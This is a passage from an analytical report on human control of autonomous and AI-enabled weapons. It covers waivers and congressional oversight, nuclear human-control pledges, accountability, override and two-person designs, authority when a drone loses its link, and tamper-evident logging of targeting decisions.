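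Others want a broader directive. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software from detection to attack as a weapon system. This would address a weakness in the present rules, which treat the missile as a weapon but not the program that proposed its target. But it would also bring much ordinary software under review. A map that suggests a route might qualify, unless the drafters found a good way to separate software that shapes the choice of target from software that only helps staff do their work.

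### What Congress learns, and when

Congress does not vote on waivers, but the U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the defence secretary to notify the defence committees in writing within 30 days of issuing one. The notice must describe the weapon, give the reason for the waiver and estimate how long it will last. It must be unclassified but may include a classified annex. The requirement also covers any successor to the directive.

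In thirty days, a weapon with a waiver could take part in an entire short war before the committees learned of it. The notice also doesn't have to list the checks that officials skipped. It is useful mainly because the deputy secretary signs the waiver knowing that elected politicians will read his reasons.

An earlier provision, in the 2024 act, requires the Pentagon to notify the committees of any change to the directive itself within 30 days. If an unpublished update exists, some members of Congress should know about it. The 2025 act requires regular reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2026 act requires those reports to cover legal reviews as well.

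The bills for 2027 could go further. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's bill would require the Pentagon to write rules for AI that helps plan operations, develop targets or recommend engagements. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called that a "big change". He said that in conventional planning, many people with different expertise check one another, whereas it is almost impossible to understand how an AI system reached the same decision. Bill Bender, a retired general, supported oversight but expected lawmakers to have trouble loosening the restrictions as the technology improves. A separate Senate bill, *S. 4697* (2026), would set design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

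None of this was law by mid-November. The House had passed its bill in July by four votes, and the Senate had not taken up its own, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, the bills will expire and the Democrats, who won control of both chambers in November, will start again.

The bills also affect the Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters that Hegseth announced on 30 September. It is meant to build and supply drones and robots for all the services. A new combatant command needs legislation, and the Senate's bill would permit one. Support in Congress looked weak in early December, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines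 to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that if Congress does not act, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The command is supposed to begin work by October 2027.

Nothing public gives the new command the power to approve attacks or to waive the senior review. The planners want "acquisition and service-like authorities", which concern buying equipment and managing personnel. Special Operations Command already has powers of this kind, and the directive treats its commander like the head of a military service, who must submit autonomous weapons to the senior officials for approval. If the new command gets the same treatment, it will also need their approval. But a four-star officer whose job is to field autonomous weapons quickly will have influence with those officials, and Hegseth could change the approval rules in the overdue update.

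### Human control of nuclear weapons

Governments have made firmer promises about nuclear weapons than about any others. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a President's decision to start or end nuclear use. The same year, the United States, Britain and France jointly made a similar commitment in a paper for the Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference. Britain also promised, in its defence AI strategy, to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control at all times. In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

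The Chinese commitment covers only the decision, while the three Western governments' joint paper also covers actions that inform the decision and carry it out. If a computer wrongly reported incoming missiles to Xi, he would still make the decision, which would be consistent with his statement. The same false report might breach the Western promise, depending on whether a person had to assess the warning before it reached the leader. All these promises depend on the meaning of words such as "critical" and "control", and no government allows foreign inspectors to see how its system works. The promises also do not require the human to be the head of state. A rule that a human must decide would have allowed Eisenhower's generals to fire under instructions he had approved in advance.

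The American promise has become less certain. Rules that the Biden administration issued in October 2024 barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from this role. NSPM-11 rescinded the memorandum behind those rules, along with "associated guidance". Its public text does not mention nuclear weapons, though a classified annex may. A weaker safeguard remains in the defence authorisation act for 2025, in which Congress made it American policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a President's nuclear decisions. That principle would count against a system that launches missiles unless an officer objects, but it does not protect against an officer turning a key because of misleading information from a machine.

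### Britain, NATO and the treaty talks

Britain's rules resemble the American ones, though the wording differs. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The ministry does not insist on live supervision, which it argued could be an inappropriate constraint when a ship has to fire at a hypersonic missile faster than a person could react. It also argued that people can exercise control by setting the limits within which a system operates. A British commander, like an American one, can therefore consent in advance. The hard cases arise outside air defence, when the target is a truck or a person and waiting a few more minutes might reveal a mistake.

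In 2021, NATO members adopted principles for the responsible use of AI, including clear human responsibility and the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles are political commitments, and each ally applies its own law and policy to its own forces. This works well enough when one country both finds and attacks the target, but less well when one ally's software recommends a target and another ally's pilot bombs it, because each ally may assume that the other's rules require the careful check.

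For years, governments have discussed international rules for AI-enabled weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as incendiaries and blinding lasers. In 2019 its members endorsed eleven non-binding guiding principles, one of which is that humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons, since they cannot transfer accountability to machines. Members decide by consensus, so a single military power can block an agreement.

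The International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty restricting autonomous weapons, but no such treaty is in force. In 2021 it proposed banning autonomous weapons that attack people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand or predict. Others would be subject to limits on targets, area and duration, and humans would have to supervise them and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time. Some American weapons already have a stop override, and the proposal would make one a legal requirement for all permitted autonomous weapons. Opponents reply that existing law already forbids indiscriminate attacks by any means, and that a deactivation signal gives the enemy something to jam or imitate. The second objection is more serious, because a weapon that must stay in contact can lose its usefulness just when the enemy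 is strongest.

### Who answers for an attack

The law of war binds people and states, so a weapon cannot be guilty of violating it. The Defense Department official quoted by NOTUS placed responsibility for the lawful use of AI with the human operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This is legally correct, but it doesn't identify which person is responsible.

A person who orders or carries out an attack is responsible for their own part in it. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a superior is also responsible for the crimes of subordinates. The statute of the International Criminal Court applies this doctrine to a military commander who knew of the crimes, or should have known, and did not take reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. Britain and France have joined the court, while the United States and China have not. But the doctrine is older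 than the court, and an American military commission convicted the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita on a version of it in 1945.

Command responsibility is hard to apply to autonomous weapons because it requires a subordinate who committed a crime, and a drone that bombs the wrong house has not committed one. Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic argued in 2015 that this leaves an accountability gap. Defenders of existing law answer that the commander is directly responsible, as he would be for firing artillery into a town. This is true if he knew that the weapon was likely to hit civilians, but not if he honestly trusted a weapon that had passed its tests. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, and even the courts that accept recklessness do not convict for an ordinary mistake.

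Responsibility shifts according to how the missing consent came about.

A commander who delegates consent to attack is responsible for the terms he sets, and for failing to correct them once he learns that they are producing bad attacks. The crew or operator is responsible for whether the circumstances match those terms. If a delegation allows attacks on any vehicle leaving a compound and the operator sees children climbing into one, the delegation does not excuse him for attacking it.

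The deputy secretary answers to the President and Congress for waiving review and sending out a weapon without the usual approvals. It would be much harder to hold him criminally responsible for a particular attack months later that he knew nothing about. A commander who wasn't warned that the weapon had skipped review also has a good excuse, because the statute requires notice to Congress but not to the unit receiving the weapon.

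An officer who forces an attack after the software has rejected it is responsible for the decision, and the rejection is evidence that he knew of the risk. An officer might therefore prefer software that never rejects an attack. The responsibility of an officer who fails to stop an attack is less clear. He may be guilty of neglecting his duty if he had time and information, as the battle watch officer on the Truman's strike group apparently did for almost five minutes. Blaming him would be unfair if he had only eight seconds and an ambiguous symbol on a screen. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone" because he takes the blame for a system he had little control over.

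In practice, armed forces have mostly disciplined personnel rather than prosecuting them, as the US Navy did with the captain of the Gettysburg. The state remains responsible under international law for an unlawful attack by its forces, even if no individual has committed a crime. State responsibility can lead to compensation for the victims, but it gives the next operator or deputy secretary little personal reason to be careful.

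## How can an override be made available and still be limited?

Directive 3000.09 does not say whether an officer may force a weapon to fire after its software has blocked the shot. One option is to let any qualified person stop an engagement, but require two qualified people to override the software's block.

The argument for this asymmetry is that wrongly stopping an attack is usually easier to correct than wrongly forcing one. A parked truck will probably still be there when the commander orders a second attempt, but nobody can bring back people killed in an attack that should not have happened. The rule also suits how people use each override. Someone who stops an attack may have just seen a child at the edge of the screen and have no time to persuade a colleague. Someone who wants to force an attack is claiming that the software is wrong, and a colleague can check that claim.

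The price is more wrongful stops. Suppose that five people can each stop an engagement, and that each of them wrongly stops one proper engagement in 100. If their mistakes are independent, the probability that at least one of them stops a proper engagement is

1 − 0.99⁵ = 0.049.

The unit therefore loses about one proper engagement in twenty. That may be tolerable if the target is a truck, but it is much harder to accept if it is a missile heading for a ship.

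### When stopping is the deadly mistake

In missile defence, wrongly stopping an interception may kill the crew, while wrongly firing at a piece of debris wastes an interceptor. The main premise of the asymmetry argument, that a wrongful stop can be corrected later, is then false.

It is better to let one person order a stop, and to limit what the stop does, than to require two people. When the USS Gettysburg fired at returning American aircraft, an immediate order from one person might have prevented the second launch. Waiting for a second person to approve that order would have taken too long. A stop could apply to a single track, so that the ship can still fire at others. Aegis ships have a switch that blocks all missile launches, which is useful in a serious malfunction, but using it to save one friendly aircraft is dangerous when four missiles are approaching.

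The person who stopped an engagement should also be able to lift the stop alone, because lifting it only restores an engagement that somebody had already authorised. If lifting it required two people, a ship could be lost after a mistaken stop while the crew looked for the second person.

The opposite problem arises when the software wrongly blocks fire on a real missile. With ten seconds left, a crew may not find a second approver in time. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI laboratories, reproduces the catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The control on dual authorisation requires two authorised people to approve any command on a list the organisation sets. NIST cautions organisations to consider the risk of this requirement where public or environmental safety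 depends on an immediate response.

NIST leaves the solution to the organisation. On a ship, the captain could give the second consent beforehand, for the duration of an attack and for particular kinds of refusal. One officer could then act alone within those limits. As with other advance delegations, the captain may not have foreseen the case that occurs.

### Arkin's two overrides

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, produced an early design for both kinds of override. He proposed the project to the US Army Research Office in 2006 and received $300,000 over three years, according to Communications of the ACM. The project was meant to keep armed robots within the laws of war and the rules of engagement.

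The part that blocks attacks is called the ethical governor. It sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out, and works in stages:

1. The robot's sensor data and outside intelligence become simple statements, such as "the target has been identified" or "the target is near a medical facility".
2. The governor compares these statements with its prohibitions, which come mostly from the law of war. If any prohibition applies, it blocks the attack.
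3. It then looks for an obligation to attack, which must come from the rules of engagement for that mission. Without one, it also blocks the attack.
4. If the attack has passed both checks, the software searches for a combination of weapon and firing position that would destroy the target with the least harm to others. If every combination would do too much harm, the robot does not fire.

The third stage is unusually strict because somebody must have ordered the robot to attack that kind of target, even if the law permits the attack.

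*Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) describes how a second component, the responsibility advisor, checks an operator's identity and training before a mission. The operator chooses from missions that a superior has approved, reads and accepts each obligation separately, and reviews any prohibitions that have changed since his training. He then types his name to accept responsibility.

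During the mission, the operator can stop an attack at once from the console without giving a reason first. To force an attack, he must read each prohibition that it might violate, with the reasons for the prohibition, and tick it off. The override also needs coded authorisation from two people, "ideally the operator and his immediate superior". Their messages must be independent, arrive in the right order and come from outside the vehicle carrying the weapon. The system then automatically notifies higher authorities and sends a record to military lawyers and to unspecified international authorities. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that he hoped the message to the lawyers would discourage illegal attacks.

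Arkin and colleagues were unsure whether to include the release override. They based it on the philosopher Michael Walzer's argument that leaders may break the laws of war only in the face of imminent catastrophe, and must then bear the guilt. But they generally recommended against using it and thought it might be wise to leave it out, so that the robot could err only by not firing.

One detail of the logic needs care. In the 2009 design, an override reverses the governor's current setting, so the same signal turns "fire" into "do not fire" and the other way round. Suppose an operator presses it to stop an attack just as the governor itself withdraws permission. Taken literally, the logic would turn the refusal back into permission. The two-person rule ought to prevent that, but separate commands would avoid the problem altogether. Let G mean that the governor permits the attack, K₁ and K₂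 that the two approvers have each decided to force it, and S that somebody has pressed stop. The weapon may fire only if

(G or (K₁ and K₂)) and not S.

With this rule, pressing stop can never cause an attack, and one person's stop defeats two people's decision to force.

### Objections to the governor

The governor can only apply its rules to the data it receives from sensors and databases. Arkin assumed that robots would eventually be able to tell legitimate targets from civilians reliably, which his critics doubted. Even a governor with a perfect rule against attacking schools would not have blocked the strike on the school at Minab if its database listed the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

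The philosopher Robert Sparrow objected that nobody could justly be blamed for a war crime committed by a fully autonomous robot. Arkin and colleagues replied that responsibility is clear if people accept it explicitly at every step. This only partly answers the objection, because an operator's typed name proves that he was told the rules but doesn't give him control over a sensor that mistakes a tractor for a tank. If armed forces treat the signature as settling the matter, he may be blamed for failures he couldn't control, becoming what Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

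Andreas Matthias raised the related objection that operators can't predict what a machine that learns will do. Arkin's team answered that the governor's rules were written out so that people could inspect and correct them, and that no rule would change during a mission. This answer holds for the rules, but today's weapons often use trained neural networks to recognise targets, and nobody can read a neural network like a list of prohibitions. The objection therefore still applies to target identification, on which the rules depend.

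The release override also combines two different requests. An officer may think the software is wrong about the facts, or he may accept the facts and want to attack anyway. Arkin's reasoning from Walzer is about the second case, in which a successful override may be a war crime. The first case is easier to defend and probably more common. A better design would let officers correct a mistaken identification, with evidence, but give them no way to switch off the prohibition on attacking civilians.

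The published tests give little evidence about whether any of this changes behaviour. One scenario was based on a real decision in 2006 not to bomb Taliban fighters gathered in a cemetery. The prototype displayed an obligation to attack the fighters and a prohibition on doing so near cultural property. In another scenario, based on video of an Apache helicopter crew killing a wounded man, it displayed the rules on prisoners and the wounded. An experimenter played the user both times, so the tests showed that the right warnings appeared on the screen, and the team left it to later experiments to test whether people followed them. The prototype covered the briefing before a mission, and the override interface remained a concept. Arkin said he had received "little or no feedback" from the Pentagon, and there is no public sign that it adopted the design.

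### What each limit prevents

Suppose software on an armed drone has classified a vehicle as a school bus and blocked an attack, but a captain watching the video thinks it is a rocket launcher under a tarpaulin. If armed forces allow him to seek an override, they can limit it in several ways.

The first limit is on who may request an override. If only the holders of listed posts can request one, a frightened soldier at the console, a visiting general and the manufacturer's technician cannot. The list should name posts and deputies, because a particular person may be asleep or dead. Being on the list does not give someone permission to attack. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) makes the same distinction for AI programs that use other software on someone's behalf. A valid login establishes who is asking, but the system must still check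 whether that person may take this particular action.

The override should then cover one vehicle, one weapon and the one check that the captain disputes. Without that limit, an override meant for the supposed bus might also switch off the rule that keeps the drone's missiles away from a hospital down the road. The override should also expire, perhaps after two minutes. Otherwise the captain might use it again once the vehicle has parked among houses, or forget that it is on, as a crew might leave a battle-short switch on after the fighting ends.

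A captain who has to give a reason for an override must say what the software got wrong and how he knows. Somebody else can check "rocket tubes visible under the cover at 14:06" against the video, but cannot check "operational necessity". The Pentagon's September memorandum on defences against drones requires officials to explain why they refuse equipment requests. For release overrides, the person who wants the weapon to fire should have to explain, rather than the person who refuses.

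The second approver should be outside the captain's chain of command, such as an officer in another headquarters with his own access to the video. Arkin's choice of the operator's immediate superior protects against an impulsive operator, but not against a superior who wants the attack and can order his subordinate to ask for it. NIST suggests that organisations rotate these duties to reduce the risk of collusion. Rotation also makes it harder for two people to fall into the habit of approving each other's requests.

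Automatic notice to a higher command prevents a unit from using overrides without its superiors knowing. The notice should go out when the approvers grant the override, so that someone can still stop the attack. Automatic copies of requests would have helped at Srebrenica, where officers rejected requests for air support without referring them to their superiors.

Someone outside the unit should later review both the override and the refusal. If the captain was wrong, he may need retraining or discipline. If the software was wrong, engineers should correct it before the next crew encounters the same fault. The review requires complete, unaltered records.

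Even careful officers may make more bad overrides than good ones if the software is usually right. Imagine 100 refusals, of which 90 are correct and 10 are mistaken. An officer who overrides 8 of the 10 mistaken refusals, and only a tenth of the correct ones, makes

8 + 9 = 17

overrides, and 9 of them are wrong. He has judged most cases correctly, yet more than half of his overrides lead to attacks that should not happen. A second approver with separate information is useful here because he sees only the 17 cases and can look closely at each.

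### How emergency access became routine in hospitals

There are no public figures on how often officers override targeting software, but hospitals have measured a similar problem. Many electronic record systems let staff open a patient's file without the usual permission in an emergency, which is called "breaking the glass" after the cover on a fire alarm. Staff give a reason, the system records it, and somebody can check later whether the access was justified.

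Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems Based on Audit Trails from Access Logs*, examined a month of records from Norwegian hospitals. More than two-fifths of users had opened files through the exception mechanism, and they had done so for more than half of the patients in the log. Røstad and Edsberg concluded that this was too frequent and widespread to count as exceptional. They also thought it infeasible to audit the log for misuse, because it was so large and so many of the recorded reasons were standard or uninformative phrases.

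The limits had therefore weakened one another. Staff gave reasons for using the emergency route, but reviewers could learn little from them, and staff used it too often for review to be practical. Doctors and nurses used it for everyday work, apparently because the ordinary permissions did not fit the way they moved between patients.

Hospitals are an imperfect comparison for weapons. A hospital has good reason to make emergency access easy, because a missing allergy record can kill a patient, while most unnecessary accesses do no visible harm. Far fewer people would be able to override a weapon, and each override would matter much more. But overrides could become routine there too if targeting software blocked too many lawful attacks. Officers would learn to expect false alarms, the second approver would start to approve out of habit, and the written reasons would become stock phrases.

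Commanders can track the share of the software's refusals that are overridden. If that share rises, requiring another signature may only add paperwork. Commanders should first find out whether the software is refusing attacks it should allow. If they can't tell, they should suspend the override or the weapon.

### Splitting authority with cryptography

An organisation can enforce some of these limits mathematically as well as through orders. Secret sharing, for example, divides a secret number among several people so that only a large enough group of them can recover it.

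Suppose the secret is 7 and any two of three officers should be able to recover it. A trusted person picks a random number, say 5, and draws the line

y = 7 + 5x.

The first officer receives the point x = 1, y = 12, the second receives x = 2, y = 17, and the third receives x = 3, y = 22. Any two points determine a line, so the first two officers can work out that it rises by 5 at each step and that its value at x = 0 is 12 − 5 = 7. An officer acting alone has only one point, and many lines pass through it. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps round, like the hours on a clock, so that a single share reveals nothing about the secret.

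The drawback is that the officers have to assemble the secret to use it, and after that, whoever holds it no longer needs the others.

Threshold signatures let several officers sign a message jointly without anyone assembling the private key. A digital signature is a number calculated from a message and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check it, and changing a single character of the message makes it invalid. In a threshold scheme, each officer uses a share of the private key to produce part of a signature, and enough parts combine into one valid signature.

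An authorisation for a weapon could then work as follows:

1. A commander writes a message that names the weapon, the area, the kind of target, the start time and the expiry time. It also has a serial number, so that nobody can use the same permission twice.
2. The commander and a second approver each read the message and add their part of the signature.
3. The weapon checks the combined signature, the serial number, its own position and the time.
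4. If any check fails, or the permission has expired, the weapon treats itself as unauthorised.

This limits consent to specific terms. If an officer approves an attack in one valley for 20 minutes, no one can use that approval to attack the next valley tomorrow. It also lets approvers in different cities or countries act without meeting. But the mathematics can't show that they read the message or had separate information.

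Cryptography also can't control a weapon forever once one party possesses it. The signature protects the permission, but a computer inside the weapon has to check the signature and act on the result. A government with the weapon, engineers and enough time may be able to replace that computer or take the explosive for another use. Physical protection can delay this and make it more obvious. The American key on Britain's Thor missiles had the same weakness. A state that wants a lasting veto therefore has to keep custody of something the other side can't replace, such as the warhead.

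### Proposals from 2026

Several recent papers combine these ideas into complete systems. They are proposals, and none describes a weapons system in service.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes registering every AI system to an identifiable person or organisation and checking each of its actions against written instructions that a computer can apply. In a weapon, those instructions would include the rules of engagement and the mission plan. The checking software could allow an action, refuse it or refer it to a named officer. No one could delegate more authority than they held.

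For selected kinds of attack, the design requires separate approval from several officers, such as a commander and a legal officer. Each officer's system contributes a share of the credential, and the attack cannot proceed until enough shares are combined. Because different people administer those systems, one compromised component could not authorise force alone. This would enforce the requirement for a second approver outside the chain of command much better than a written rule.

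Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that an officer can still approve an attack without thinking about it, and that the system would merely record the approval. The commander and the legal officer must still judge whether an attack is lawful. They also say that their claims that the design prevents certain failures still need a formal specification and a full account of the possible threats. The team is running simulations that compare harm from AI systems with and without the architecture, but has not yet reported the results.

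Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, respond to the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. They propose treating a company's model as a replaceable part that produces analysis and can never trigger an attack directly. State-owned software would surround it, choose which model to use, apply the state's own restrictions, require human approval and keep the records.

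This would rightly limit the release override to the state's own software. If that software blocked an attack, authorised officers could review the block without asking a supplier. If the supplier's model refused to analyse an image, officers could not force it to, but they could send the image to another model or a human analyst. Wei and Shu describe their argument as conceptual rather than experimental. Replacing a model during a battle is also difficult in practice, because a substitute may make different mistakes and staff would have to test it beforehand.

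The review by Surapani and colleagues suggests that practice lags behind such designs, even in ordinary business software. They drew on 89 sources about AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with other software. They argue that every important action should be traceable to a person, stay within what that person delegated, and be open to challenge afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three requirements. A weapon would have to meet them while an enemy tried to jam its communications.

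### Twenty minutes, and a link lost at minute 12

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it and explodes. Suppose a commander authorises one to attack rocket launchers in one valley for 20 minutes. An operator watches through a radio link and can stop any attack. At minute 12 the link fails. The munition has enough fuel to fly until minute 45.

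A real launcher then drives into the open at minute 15, and a friendly convoy enters the valley at minute 25. The munition's designers can't know about either event in advance. The outcome depends on what the munition is authorised to do after it loses the link.

| Rule after the link fails | Can attack until | Launcher at minute 15 | Convoy at minute 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority continues | Minute 45, when fuel runs out | Can be attacked | At risk |
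| Authority lapses at once | Minute 12 | Escapes | Safe |
| Authority lapses at expiry | Minute 20 | Can be attacked | Safe |

If authority continues, the munition can attack for 33 minutes while nobody can stop it, and 25 of those minutes fall after the period the commander approved. This would conflict with Directive 3000.09, because the munition would not break off at the limits its commander set and could not request operator input.

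If authority to attack lapses as soon as the link is lost, the weapon won't carry out an attack the operator can't stop. But an enemy who can jam the link then has a complete defence, and a launcher that escapes may fire on a town 15 minutes later. The rule makes the most sense where civilians are nearby and a launcher that escapes would do limited harm.

Letting the munition's authority lapse at expiry is a compromise that leaves eight minutes without a stop override. Blycha and colleagues propose this kind of rule for a weapon that has lost contact. The weapon's authority ends at the limits of area, time and target that the commander set beforehand, and a recall takes effect only when the link returns. If the commander learned at minute 14 that a bus was heading for the valley, his recall would not reach the munition in time, and the munition could act on the cancelled order until its authority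 expired.

Some invented figures show what is at stake. Suppose that in each minute there is a 3 per cent chance that a launcher appears, and a 0.5 per cent chance that the munition mistakes something harmless for one in a way the operator would have caught. Over eight minutes, the probability of at least one launcher is

1 − 0.97⁸ = 0.22,

and the probability of at least one such mistake is

1 − 0.995⁸ = 0.04.

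With a period of 33 minutes, the chance of finding a launcher roughly triples, to 0.63, and the chance of a mistake nearly quadruples, to 0.15. These figures alone may give only a weak reason to prefer the shorter period. The better reason for expiry is that the rates change. The commander judged the valley on what he knew about the next 20 minutes, and by minute 25 the convoy has made his judgement out of date.

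The link could also have failed in the first minute, so a commander should approve 20 minutes only if he would accept being unable to recall the munition for all of that time. Otherwise, he can shorten the period or have authority end three minutes after the link fails, if it has not already expired. With the three-minute limit, the munition's authority in this case would end at minute 15, leaving it only moments to attack the launcher. The commander might let authority continue until expiry over open sea but end it as soon as the link fails over a town.

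The order must also specify what has to happen before the deadline. If the final dive takes 15 seconds and the explosion must come before the 20-minute mark, the munition can't begin a dive after 19 minutes and 45 seconds. A munition that has lost its authority to attack still carries explosives, so it needs somewhere to go, such as a recovery area or empty ground that the commander has chosen beforehand.

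Suppose the link returns at minute 22 and the operator sees a launcher. Although he can watch the attack and stop it, he may not know about the convoy, so he should ask the commander for a new authorisation instead of extending the old one by a few minutes. The launcher may drive away while he waits, which is a drawback of setting a time limit.

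## What must be logged, and who can audit it?

Suppose the munition in the valley attacks something at minute 17, five minutes after its radio link failed, and villagers claim that it hit a bus. The commander had approved attacks on rocket launchers until minute 20. To judge whether that approval covered the attack, an investigator needs to know what the order allowed, what the munition's sensors detected, how its software classified the object and where the munition exploded. Without those records, she has to rely on what the villagers and the commander tell her.

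### The contents of a record

A record should include enough detail, beyond a list of approvals, for someone who was not there to work out what each person could have known and done at the time.

| What to keep | Why an outsider needs it |
|---|---|
| Sensor data, and the screen as the approver saw it | The two can differ, and the approver acted on the screen |
| Model and software version, with its settings | An update can give the same image a different label |
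| Which equipment was working | A missing friendly signal may only mean a broken receiver |
| The order and the rules in force | They determine what the crew could attack at that hour |
| Each person's identity, post and authority | The right officer may have been off duty |
| Times, from one clock | A stop order may have come before or after the launch |
| Refusals, and requests nobody answered | Without them, nobody can tell whether review ever stops anything |
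| Overrides, with reasons and the second approver | Reviewers can check a specific reason against the video |
| What the weapon did | It may not have done what the approver decided |

Logs need to record what operators' screens showed, which is easy to overlook. Navy investigators judged the captain of the USS Gettysburg, which fired on American jets in 2024, by "the information he had at hand", according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). They could apply that standard only if they knew what his crew's displays showed. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* lists out-of-date identification images and missing displays among the faults. A log of only the ship's radar data would have made the people on watch look better informed than they were.

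The software version matters because a weapon's legal review covers the software the lawyers saw. Blycha and colleagues propose registering each military system with the exact state of its model, and tying the review to that state. If a supplier later replaces the model, an auditor can then see that the lawyers reviewed the earlier version.

An article on The Cove proposes a record for every strike that an AI recommended. The record would list the model, its confidence, the evidence people used to verify the target, and any doubts about the training data. The unit would also decide beforehand who convenes the review and how long to keep the files. This is a good start, but it would leave out the recommendations that officers rejected. Similarly, the record of the last request for aircraft at Srebrenica is missing.

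### The tapes from the Vincennes

The inquiry into the USS Vincennes, the cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, had unusually good records but some important gaps. A courier collected the ship's data tapes two days after the attack, and a Navy laboratory in Virginia signed for them the next day. According to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), analysts could reconstruct, second by second, which buttons operators had pressed at the main combat consoles and what information was available on their readouts.

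The tapes contradicted the Vincennes's reports. About 25 minutes after its missiles hit, the ship reported that it had shot down an F-14. Later that day it reported that the aircraft had been descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots. The tapes showed the aircraft climbing through 13,500 feet at 383 knots when the first missile struck.

Several crew members remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, traced one man's memory of it to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile struck, when the wreck was falling into the sea. Without the tapes, Fogarty would have had several witnesses who seemed sincere and agreed with one another but were wrong. The crew of a nearby frigate remembered a climbing aircraft, but no other ship had data tapes that could have shown which crew was right.

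Analysts could not extract data from the system that ran the large displays, so they could not determine what the captain, his adviser on air threats or the ship's tactical action officer had done at their consoles. The published report relies on the crew's memories for what they said to one another over the internal circuits. Fogarty thought that the petty officer who kept reporting that the aircraft was descending might have read out only its range, which others mistook for its altitude. A voice recording could have confirmed or ruled that out. Some of the times in the reconstruction are estimates, and Fogarty warned that the events they refer to may be out of order.

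*The Fog of War*, a later history from the Naval History and Heritage Command, offers another explanation. According to this account, Captain Rogers asked about the airliner by its first track number, 4474, after the computer had reassigned that number to an American jet. He was told that 4474 was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet, not the airliner. The data published in 1988 are consistent with this. Shortly before the decision to fire, an operator called up track 4474 for five seconds, when it was 110 nautical miles away and moving at 448 knots. Fogarty had blamed stress and ruled out a related mix-up, in which two aircraft share a number. Outsiders can still compare the two explanations because the Department of Defense published the timeline.

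### A chain of three entries

Couriers and signed receipts protected the Vincennes tapes. Logs today are usually computer files, and someone with enough access can change a file without leaving a visible trace. A tamper-evident log lets other people detect such changes, though it doesn't prevent them.

A hash chain relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any file into a short number called a hash. Changing the file changes the hash, and in practice nobody can find a different file with the same hash. The computer calculates each log entry's hash from the entry itself and the previous entry's hash.

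Imagine a log with three entries, which the computer represents by the numbers in brackets:

1. At 14:05, the software recommends a strike on vehicle 7 (12).
2. At 14:06, the captain refuses (35).
3. At 14:08, the unit fires a missile at vehicle 7 (50).

As a toy hash, multiply the previous hash by 7, add the new entry's number and keep the last two digits. The first entry has nothing before it, so its hash is 12. The next two are

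35 + 7 × 12 = 119, which gives 19, and

50 + 7 × 19 = 183, which gives 83.

Somebody could try to hide an unauthorised attack by changing the captain's refusal to an approval, which the computer represents as 36. The second hash would then become 20 and the third 90. Anyone who wrote down 83 at the time could tell that the log had changed. Deleting the refusal altogether would make the last hash 34.

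The toy version is easy to cheat by also changing the third entry's number from 50 to 43, which brings the last hash back to 83. Real hash functions rule out such substitutions in practice, so it is very difficult to "rewrite history" in a chained log, as *Authenticated Append-only Skip Lists* puts it.

But someone who controls the whole log doesn't need a substitution, because he can recalculate every later hash and present a consistent log that ends in 90. Auditors can detect this only if someone he doesn't control already has the original hash, 83. A unit must therefore frequently send its latest hash to an outside custodian. If it sends one every midnight, an officer has until then to rewrite that afternoon's entries.

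### Merkle trees and separate custodians

A long hash chain is slow to check because an auditor who verifies a January entry against a December hash has to recalculate every hash in between. A Merkle tree arranges the hashes so that she can skip most of that work.

transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates this with four records. The computer hashes each record, then combines the hashes of records 1 and 2 into one hash and those of records 3 and 4 into another. Finally, it combines those two into a single top hash. If anyone changes record 3, its own hash changes, and so do the hash for its pair and the top hash.

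To prove that record 3 is in the log, the unit gives the auditor that record, the hash of record 4 and the combined hash of records 1 and 2. She calculates the top hash from these and compares it with the one she already holds. Doubling the number of records adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of a million records needs about 20 hashes. She learns nothing about the other records, provided each contains a random number. Otherwise she could guess a short entry such as "refused", hash it and see whether it matches.

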